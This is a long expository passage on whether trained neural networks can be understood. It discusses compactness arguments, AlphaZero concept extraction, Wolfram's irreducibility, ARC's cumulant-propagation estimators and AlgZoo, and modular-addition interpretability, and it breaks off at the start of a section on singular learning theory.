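The scaling formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but it gives no way to convert that difference into examination marks. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models on 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of writing, and Chinchilla predicted the text better in all 19. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examinations in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored higher in 51, the same in two and lower in four, and its average was more than seven percentage points higher. In college mathematics it got 32% of the questions right and Gopher 37%. With about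 a hundred questions, this difference could be chance, but the formula could not have predicted it either way.

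## Go and image-recognition networks: short training code, long results

A scaling law reduces a trained network to one number. To learn how the network recognises a cat, one can look instead at its training code and its weights, both of which engineers have in full. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that people understand how such networks are made, but not how they work.

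### The argument from compactness

The argument runs as follows:

1. To understand a system in any meaningful sense, people need a compact description of it. Lillicrap and Kording add that this holds "at least so far".
2. The training code is compact, and students who take a course in deep learning come to understand it.
3. The trained weights hold knowledge of a complicated world, and nobody can compress them to a size that people can read.
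4. People therefore understand the making of the network and not its workings.

Tic-tac-toe strategy can be compressed into three rules. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows these rules never loses. For Go, Lillicrap and Kording count roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, from 800 moves with 100 possibilities each. A rule that excludes half of them hardly helps, since it would take about 5,300 halvings to reach a single game. They also think the useful rules of Go have a heavy tail, so any short list leaves out much of what a strong player needs.

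To illustrate such a tail with invented numbers, suppose that the k-th most useful rule is worth an amount proportional to k^(−1.34). This is the ranking that Michaud and colleagues' theory would give for a language model's skills if the size exponent were 0.34. The first ten rules then supply about 63% of the total value, which would help a beginner a great deal but be useless against a champion. The first thousand supply about 92%, and reaching 99% takes more than 400,000.

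Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As of 2019, researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That figure is now dated, and it showed only what the methods of the time could do. Printed 500 to a page, that many numbers would fill 200 pages, and nobody could learn how to recognise a dog by reading them. Even the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form people can read.

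Lillicrap and Kording attribute the length of trained networks to the complexity of the world. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No principle yields these facts, so anything that knows them has to store them one by one. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects in this way, and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Before counting a network's workings as understood, they would want an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a good image-recognition network without training it.

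### Why the comparison with a gas fails

Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain's activity compactly, as a few variables describe a gas. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy fails for complicated tasks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, and collisions soon erase the traces of where an atom has been. Each brain cell, however, may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The same is true of a trained network, whose weights are useful only because they retain traces of the training data.

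However, a typical microstate of a gas cannot be compressed either. The entropy of a litre of nitrogen in a warm room is about 33 bits per molecule, so recording such a microstate takes about 8 × 10²³ bits. The gas law is short because almost all of this information is irrelevant to the quantities it relates. Whether a network has a compact description therefore depends on which of its quantities someone wants to know. Five constants largely suffice to describe its average loss, but most of the weights may matter for its answer to a particular photograph.

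A system can have a compact theory even if its parts differ from one another and store memories. Physicists have such theories for spin glasses and Hopfield networks, but these theories don't give the ground state of a particular spin glass or the patterns stored in a particular network. Losing this kind of detail is harmless for a gas, because nobody needs to know which molecule hit the wall, but people often want to know what a network has stored.

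Lillicrap and Kording allow for lossy descriptions, and say that a rough model of how the brain computes eye movements might improve predictions. They claim that no compact model can do the brain's work where the environment has no compact description. That seems right, but it is a claim about replacing the system, and the gas law cannot replace a gas either, for example in inflating a tyre.

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) disagree with Lillicrap and Kording about networks. They also rate the statistical description of a gas very low, because it covers few of the facts about the gas and gives little control over them. By their standard, full understanding requires descriptions at every level, with nothing surprising left between one level and the next. Hardly any science meets this standard, and applying it would rule out physicists' clearest case of understanding.

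### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

The number of possible games is poor evidence that a game has no compact strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough large heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go. Yet in 1901 Charles Bouton published a perfect strategy that fits in one sentence: the player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in each column. Better evidence that Go has no compact strategy is that players have long tried to put their skill into instructional books and have largely failed.

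Go also fits the third premise less well than photographs do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Anyone who has the rules, the training code and the random numbers used in training can in principle regenerate its weights, apart from rounding differences between machines. In the strict sense of information theory, then, the weights have a description much shorter than a list of their values. Regenerating an image network's weights would also require the training photographs, which take up far more space than the weights.

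A short description of this kind explains little, because one has to rerun millions of games to learn anything from it. It is like Nicod's single axiom for propositional logic, which is as short as possible but almost unusable. A compact description therefore gives understanding only if one can also work out its consequences in practice.

Ierusalem and Senin imagine comparing a network of 1,000 weights with a program of 10,000 lines of code. They say people would still understand the code better, although it is longer. The example suggests that understanding a description depends on whether it divides into parts that make sense separately, rather than on how short it is. A textbook of cell biology runs to more than a thousand pages, and biologists understand cells partly because they can read one chapter at a time. In 200 pages of compressed weights, no page makes sense on its own.

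Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), makes a related objection, drawing on de Regt. He separates understanding a theory, which means being able to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it. Thompson reads Lillicrap and Kording as concerned with understanding a theory. That can change over time, so a description that is unintelligible now may become intelligible later. He also warns that a fixed preference for simple theories may lead away from the truth if the truth is complicated.

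The second premise is weaker than it looks. An engineer knows what each line of the training code does, which helps her adapt it to new tasks. But Ierusalem and Senin observe that nobody can always say what a mistake in a network's architecture will affect, or why. Theorists still cannot explain quantitatively why the sharpness of the loss rises as realistic networks train, although every step of that training is in the code. By Dirac's test, people understand the lines of the code better than they understand training.

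Chris Olah and colleagues, by contrast, accepted that the weights would need a long description and hoped that its parts would make sense. In a 2020 passage quoted in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, they proposed tracing every neuron in a network and its connections, even if it took thousands of hours.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A description that covers only a small part of a network may still teach people something. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players did not already have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

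AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. They started from positions where one version of AlphaZero and a somewhat stronger version disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines from its search. They then looked for a direction, with as few nonzero components as possible, along which the activity was consistently higher or consistently lower in the chosen line. To check the method, they applied it to concepts that chess players already have names for. When they pushed the activity along the direction for one of these concepts, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions.

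Most of the new candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they trained an early version of AlphaZero, which did not yet know the concept, on positions illustrating it. They kept the candidate only if this training improved its play on positions it had not seen, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only directions that were easier to build from the activity in AlphaZero's own games than from the activity in human games, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both.

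The human experiment had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the percentages and the experiment's design.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
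|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Schut and colleagues concede that the difficulty of the puzzles may have varied, and with so few puzzles, an easier second set could explain part of the gain. All four grandmasters studied concept puzzles, so the experiment cannot show whether they learned the concepts or just became used to AlphaZero's style. Some of the network students studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, and they learned the concepts more slowly.

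The individual concepts are hard to put into words. One combines improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's, and exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one puzzle illustrating this concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn's new position makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four after it. Another grandmaster, studying a different concept, found the right move before the lesson but missed the right move in a new position afterwards.

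Schut and colleagues taught with examples instead of a new vocabulary, so the grandmasters acquired a skill more than a principle they could state. They learned mostly about chess, just as a scientist who uses a network to understand storms learns mostly about storms. They also became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen, which is a little understanding of the program itself. This is weak evidence that something less than a full description can help. It is not evidence against the heavy tail, since nobody knows how many such concepts AlphaZero has or how much of its strength the surviving ones account for.

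### A designed mechanism and a learned algorithm

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that nobody knows how networks work. They argue that people designed and built the mechanism, and know both its purpose and the function it is supposed to approximate. Experts understand pendulums and databases even though they cannot always predict how these will behave. Guest and colleagues suspect that calling networks black boxes helps sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

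A blog post titled *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* replies with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithms it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. The post grants that people know the first and third levels for neural networks, but says they do not know the second, because training finds the algorithm and no programmer writes it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same three levels to language models.

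The post illustrates this level with an ordinary chess program. An opponent who knows that the program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. Knowing that the program plays chess, or which processor it runs on, doesn't help the opponent do this. According to the post, Guest and colleagues regard a network as a compressed store of its training data. The post argues in response that data can be compressed in many ways, and that choosing one amounts to choosing an algorithm. For instance, if a network reduced every chess position to a count of the pieces, its way of compressing games would also be a method of playing.

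Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, draws a similar line between the mathematics for making networks, which people understand, and how the networks do what they do. The line is not always sharp. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" for language models, because anyone who separates the levels has to justify where the boundaries go. A network's algorithm may have several good descriptions, at different degrees of detail.

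Guest and colleagues are right that we can understand a system without being able to predict it, as physicists understand a gas without predicting the path of each molecule. But their comparison with pendulums also weakens their argument, because physicists know more about a double pendulum than its equation of motion. They can show, for example, that its lower arm will never swing over the top if the energy is too small, however chaotic the motion. Knowing a network's architecture and weights is more like knowing the energy function of the Ising model. That function specifies the mechanism completely, yet physicists had it for years before anyone showed that the square grid magnetises and the chain does not.

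Their claim about the function is also doubtful for image recognition. Nobody can write down the function that maps the pixels of a photograph to the word "cat". Engineers train a network because they have only examples of that function.

### Computational irreducibility

A more radical view is that there may be no short explanation of how these networks work. Stephen Wolfram bases this view on computational irreducibility in his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome that is much shorter than carrying out its steps. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, since a formula gives the planet's position a million years from now without tracing the years in between. Wolfram has argued for decades that even very simple programs are often irreducible.

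Wolfram tested the idea on systems much simpler than a neural network. One is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. At each place and step, one of two rules determines a cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. To "train" the system, he switched the rule at a random place and step, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. The goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The procedure reached this goal easily but found a different solution each time, and most solutions look like complicated patterns that just happen to last 50 steps. With a similar procedure and 50,000 random changes, he also got such a system to approximate a simple mathematical function.

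Wolfram compares the results to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation except that those stones happened to fit. He therefore expects no general story that explains to people how a trained network works. He thinks that forcing networks to be understandable would take away much of their power.

Wolfram allows for one large exception, which is that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, or features that someone can predict without following every step. The smooth behaviour of a gas is one example, and the smooth learning curves of large networks may be another. But Wolfram doubts that such curves reveal much about how a network processes information. So the gas analogy survives in his account, but it remains open whether the predictable features are the ones people care about.

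Wolfram's examples do not establish his conclusion for real networks. He infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the patterns look, but a complicated picture can have a short description. He shows that a single instance of the second rule, put in the right place, can solve a task like the 50-step one. His training normally misses this solution, so the complexity comes from the search, not the task. Networks trained by gradient descent may search differently, since they often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Gu and colleagues had a theorem for their uncomputable magnets, although it covered only specially designed grids. Wolfram has no comparable theorem for real networks.

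Irreducibility seems to fit AlphaZero's training better than its trained network. There may well be no way to get from the rules of chess to the weights without playing the games. But the trained network evaluates a position in a fixed and fairly small number of layers, and it is hard to understand because of its many weights rather than a long chain of steps. Researchers can investigate, one network at a time, whether those weights contain reducible parts. If Schut and colleagues' concepts hold up in a larger experiment, they would count as reducible parts that chess players care about.

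### What each side means by understanding

| Source | What understanding requires | Verdict on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lillicrap and Kording | A compact account that people can pass on | Their making is understood, their workings are not |
| Guest and colleagues | Knowing the mechanism, its purpose and its target function | Understood |
| *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* | Also knowing the learned algorithm, by degrees | Only partly understood |
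| Wolfram | An explanation that people can follow as a story | Impossible in general, possible in pockets |

Much of the dispute between Guest and colleagues and their critics disappears once each side says which of these it means. Lillicrap and Kording agree that the architecture and the learning rule are no mystery, and the blog post also criticizes mystification. The remaining question is whether people who know the mechanism can still discover general facts about a trained network, or whether it contains only stored data. The chess experiment gives weak evidence that there are such facts, since the grandmasters did better on unfamiliar positions after studying other examples of the same concepts.

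By the five tests, the training code is compact and graspable line by line, but answering most new questions with it requires training another network, and it doesn't show where the result will fail. The weights exactly determine the network's answer to every input, and a computer can use them to calculate the effect of altering a neuron, but they are neither compact nor graspable for people. An extracted chess concept is compact, comes from the network's own activity and helps people with new positions, but its limits are unknown. Schut and colleagues could not tell why one concept failed to transfer, and guessed that it was inherently difficult or needed more examples.

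## Small networks with fully known weights: calculating behaviour instead of sampling it

Many explanations of networks, including the chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero, describe what a network seems to do without making numerical predictions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, judges an explanation by what an algorithm can calculate with it. A good explanation should let the algorithm deduce the network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as sampling would estimate it with the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

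### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to beat because it works equally well whatever is inside the network. If single outputs have variance V, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. With a variance of 1, ten thousand runs give a typical error of 0.01. Sampling is much worse at detecting rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so a sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs altogether, and multiply them.

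ARC conjectures that structural knowledge can always match the performance of sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Each network architecture should have an algorithm, called the estimator, that works for all settings of the weights. Each setting should have an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the list of weights. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator must take no more time than sampling, be at least as accurate, and be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

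Stated this way, the principle has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so the explanation could contain that number and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting each input into two parts. One part, the context, sets the question, and the estimator averages over the other. The explanation must be finished before the context is drawn at random. A context of 30 yes-or-no choices allows about a billion questions, so a list of answers would be far too long for a network with a million weights. The explanation must therefore help answer many different questions, as it must to pass the test of answering new questions.

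The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but it is needed to exclude sampling, which already meets the demands on time and error. In ARC's example, a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs resemble those hundred. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator may return 1 only if it is given that explanation. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, but researchers can check whether a particular algorithm beats sampling on a particular class of networks.

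ARC believes the principle because, if an average differs from a rough estimate by more than chance allows, something in the structure must account for it. For example, a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs might output 1 in 49% of cases, where a rough estimate gives 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only ten of the inputs affect the output, an explanation can identify them, and the estimator can then get the exact average by running the network on all 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation shows why these runs are enough. The principle is therefore compatible with Wolfram's view that some computations have no shortcut, because the estimator may carry out as many of these computations as a sampler would.

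An explanation has no practical use if nobody can find it. In a second version of the principle, another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, where the estimator needs no explanation besides the weights. The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer without running the network on any input. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness, and are zero for an exact bell curve.

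The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. In ARC's test problem the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Each neuron in the next layer forms a weighted sum of the values before it. The cumulants of these sums follow exactly from the old cumulants and the weights. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
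3. Each neuron then applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The method approximates this function by polynomials, works out the new cumulants up to some order K, and drops the rest.
4. Repeat the last two steps for every layer. The mean at the output is the estimate.

A tiny network shows what each order of cumulant contributes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its output is the ReLU of the first neuron's value minus the second's. The hidden neurons have means of 0.399 and 0.564, variances of 0.34 and 0.68, and a covariance of 0.31. Their difference therefore has a mean of −0.165 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.40. If we treat this difference as a bell curve, the average output is 0.18. Without the covariance, it would be 0.33. The exact answer is 0.117, so the bell curve is still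 a poor approximation. Higher-order cumulants can correct part of the error.

The approximation is much better in a wide network, where each sum has many terms and different neurons are only weakly correlated. The typical covariance between two neurons in a random network of width n is about 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256. But higher orders soon require a lot of computation. With 256 neurons per layer, there are about 33,000 second-order cumulants, 2.8 million third-order ones and 183 million fourth-order ones.

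### Beating sampling on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The main test used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get reference values. Cumulant propagation beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat it by a factor of around 1,000.

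Wu and colleagues also proved that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough width, random weights drawn independently from a bell curve, a strict enough error target, and nonlinear functions that are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the networks in the experiments, though the researchers expect it to extend to them. They mainly compared the methods by counting arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that their current programs often do worse than sampling when measured by running time, because the researchers have not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware. A small share of the operations takes up most of the time.

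Cumulant propagation has the greatest advantage over sampling for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to output 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Running 5,695 samples gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in 5,695. With the same amount of computation, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%.

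All these tests average over inputs to one network whose weights are known. Wu and colleagues call this a quenched average because the weights stay fixed while the inputs vary, just as a spin glass's couplings stay fixed while its spins flip. Most infinite-width theory instead averages over random weights for given inputs, which Wu and colleagues call an annealed average. Cumulant propagation uses the weights of one particular network, as Montanari's algorithm uses the couplings of one particular spin glass. The researchers averaged the method's errors over several random networks, but only to judge how reliable it is.

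### Where depth defeats the method

With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version already did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Roberts's corrections for finite width depend on the same ratio of depth to width.

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, offered prizes for better methods of estimating the average outputs of random networks. Contestants were free to use sampling. The networks in the first phase had 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey written with the help of a language model, reports that the gain from third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46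 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. The survey attributes the failure of the simpler versions to errors that accumulate from layer to layer.

The second phase, open until 17 October 2026, uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which the organisers chose partly to make propagation more competitive. ARC still strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The first phase showed that current mechanistic algorithms do worse than sampling even on some untrained networks, but this doesn't refute ARC's view, since a better mechanistic algorithm may exist.

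### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Training makes the problem harder because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, so dropping all of them is no longer safe. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which someone has to describe, plus a random part, which propagation can handle. Nobody has yet made this into a working method. Their bolder conjecture would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the two networks' strategies.

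ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how far away that is. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained to perform simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of a network designed by hand | ARC's understanding |
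|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | Partial |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's handmade version of the smallest network has two neurons, A and B. After the first number x₀, A holds ReLU(x₀) and B holds ReLU(−x₀). After the second number x₁, A holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is A − B and the score for the second is B − A. For the list 3, 5 the final values are A = 2 and B = 0, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

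The trained version works in nearly the same way. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers lies in. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two straddle the line where the numbers are equal, so their coefficients must be almost identical. They agree to about one part in 2,048, and ARC deduced the error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000 from this. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

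#### Surprise accounting

To decide whether this counts as a full understanding, ARC adds up the coincidences on which the explanation relies. Each yes-or-no check that had to come out one way adds one bit of surprise. The signs of the ten weights account for 10 bits, the sizes of four of them (above or below 1) for 4, and the comparisons of coefficients in four regions for another 4. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, bringing the total to 40. Any surprise about the accuracy that remained after the explanation would also be added, but here the calculation is practically exact and none remains. The sum has the same form as Queloz and Beckmann's criterion for compression, which adds the length of a model to the length of what it leaves unexplained.

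On this view, an explanation is complete if its total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that training performed, both measured in bits. Without this comparison, someone could "explain" any network by checking its behaviour region by region. That works for ten weights, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise grows with it. The threshold is hard to determine. ARC says only that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, which would be 320 bits for ten 32-bit weights.

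#### The network with 432 weights

The third network has 16 neurons, and ARC found approximate roles for five of them. One neuron, for example, holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others hold the largest number that remains when a different item is left out, minus the latest. These values help locate the second-largest number, because leaving out an item changes the maximum only if that item was the largest. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not turn its partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Ten thousand sample runs would give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling by deduction on this network.

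Several readers then tried to interpret it. One found that four of the neurons are described well by a simple formula involving the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Martin Keane found that the network always gives the right answer when all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so its errors on ordinary lists must come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. Disabling almost any neuron lowered the accuracy sharply. Keane also worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is linear. These findings help explain how the network works, but they rely partly on watching it run. To meet ARC's standard, someone would still have to derive the patterns from the weights and then deduce the 95.3% accuracy from those patterns.

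### Modular addition

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda compares interpretability research to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. In 2023 he and his colleagues did this for a transformer with more than 200,000 weights. It had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping only the remainder. A clock does the same with 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

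The network turns each number a into an angle 2πka/113 and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. It then combines the two inputs by the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine, so that adding numbers becomes turning through angles. Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer. A single frequency would be unreliable, because some wrong answer always reaches 0.998 of the highest score. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies, and no wrong answer comes that close on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by removing selected frequencies from the network's calculations and checking how its performance changed.

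Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow this algorithm and check it. It is also much shorter than the list of weights, because addition modulo 113 has an exact symmetry that sines and cosines express neatly. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers has no such symmetry. A network with 16 neurons may be unable to do it perfectly, and this one doesn't, so it relies on a mixture of approximations.

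Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that add using what they called the pizza algorithm, to distinguish it from the clock algorithm above. These networks take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and their sum is 4. The sum of 7 and 9 is also 4 on this dial, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to use, a weakness the clock algorithm doesn't have.

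A summary by IAIFI, a research institute for physics and artificial intelligence, calls the change from one algorithm to the other a phase transition because a small change in the architecture can cause it. The comparison with physics is loose, but the result limits what researchers can learn from reverse-engineering one network. They can know its algorithm without knowing whether a similar network uses it. Parisi's formula, by contrast, describes the whole family of samples rather than a single one.

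### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed another way to measure an explanation. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. Running a network on every possible input always proves such a limit, but for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, this takes about 17 million runs. A shorter proof must use some fact about how the network works, such as that it gives more attention to larger numbers. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter limits.

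The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred effects, each of which shifts the result up or down by 0.01. A proof must allow for the case in which they all shift it the same way, for a total of 1. If the effects are independent, their typical total is only 0.1, and an estimator of ARC's kind may assume independence until there is evidence against it. It can therefore reach a useful answer where a short proof cannot, but that answer isn't guaranteed to be right for any individual network.

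Trying to prove how a network behaves can also expose gaps in an explanation of its algorithm. Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that use the pizza algorithm and tried to prove limits on how their ReLU neurons behave without checking every input. They found that these neurons approximate an integral, each contributing the area of a rectangle under a curve. Earlier accounts had largely treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

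### Understanding held by an algorithm

Nanda and Gross start from explanations that people can follow. ARC does not expect anyone to read the explanations it is looking for, which may be as long as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC contrasts the "full, algorithmic understanding" it wants with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers aim for, and concedes in *AlgZoo* that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

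De Regt would not call this understanding, since nobody could recognise the consequences of such an explanation without running the estimator. Queloz and Beckmann could count it as opaque understanding if it helped to predict and compress the network's behaviour. By the five tests, the explanation is derived and answers many new questions, but it need not be compact or graspable.

The explanation's length is a smaller problem than whether people can understand its parts. The formula for independent magnets of unequal strength also needs every magnet's strength, and physicists understand such magnets well because every term has the same simple form. An explanation as long as a network could likewise be readable in parts, as a textbook is. But ARC does not require explanations to be readable, and it thinks the structures inside most networks are too complicated for people to understand fully.

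Even so, people can understand the estimator's method, cumulant propagation, well enough to see, without running it, why it does better in wide networks and worse in deep ones. They would then know how the estimator reaches its answers, but not what is special about the network it describes. ARC seems to want at least this much understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC promises the prize to the method that most improves "our understanding" of estimation for random networks, and says that it is less interested in opaque code optimised by language models.

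People would also need a reason to trust an explanation they can't read. ARC does not require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. In the version where an algorithm builds the explanation during training, the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate on average over many possible training runs. This might satisfy Beisbart's condition that people have good reason to accept an explanation, but the estimates for one particular network could still be inaccurate.

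It is also unclear whether anyone can find such explanations for large networks. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of limited length has to cover the dangerous behaviour people worry about, even if that behaviour made no difference to performance in training, yet leave out countless other details that also made no difference. In a 2026 reply on the same page, a researcher who had returned to ARC claimed to have "much clearer answers" to most of these questions than a year earlier.

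Finally, an estimator can only average over inputs whose distribution someone can specify. Simple formulas describe the distribution of random numbers from a bell curve and of positions in some games, but nobody has a formula for photographs or English text. One of the main unsolved problems that Wu and colleagues list is how to handle inputs that are available only as examples.

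## Language models: free energy, measured responses and internal circuits

Researchers who study trained language models have no formula for English text, so they have to work from samples. Some apply the partition function to learning and measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights or the data. Others look inside the network for features and computations that people can recognise.

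### A partition function over weights

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, in which a microstate is a setting w of all the weights. The partition function becomes an integral:

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

Here n is the number of training examples, L(w) is the average loss, and the prior φ(w) gives the plausibility of each setting before any data arrive. The product nL takes the place of E/kT. For a language model the loss is −log p, so exp(−nL) is the probability the network gives to the whole training set, and Z is its average over all settings.

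Watanabe proved that for large n the free energy of the region around a minimum w* is approximately

−log Z ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n,

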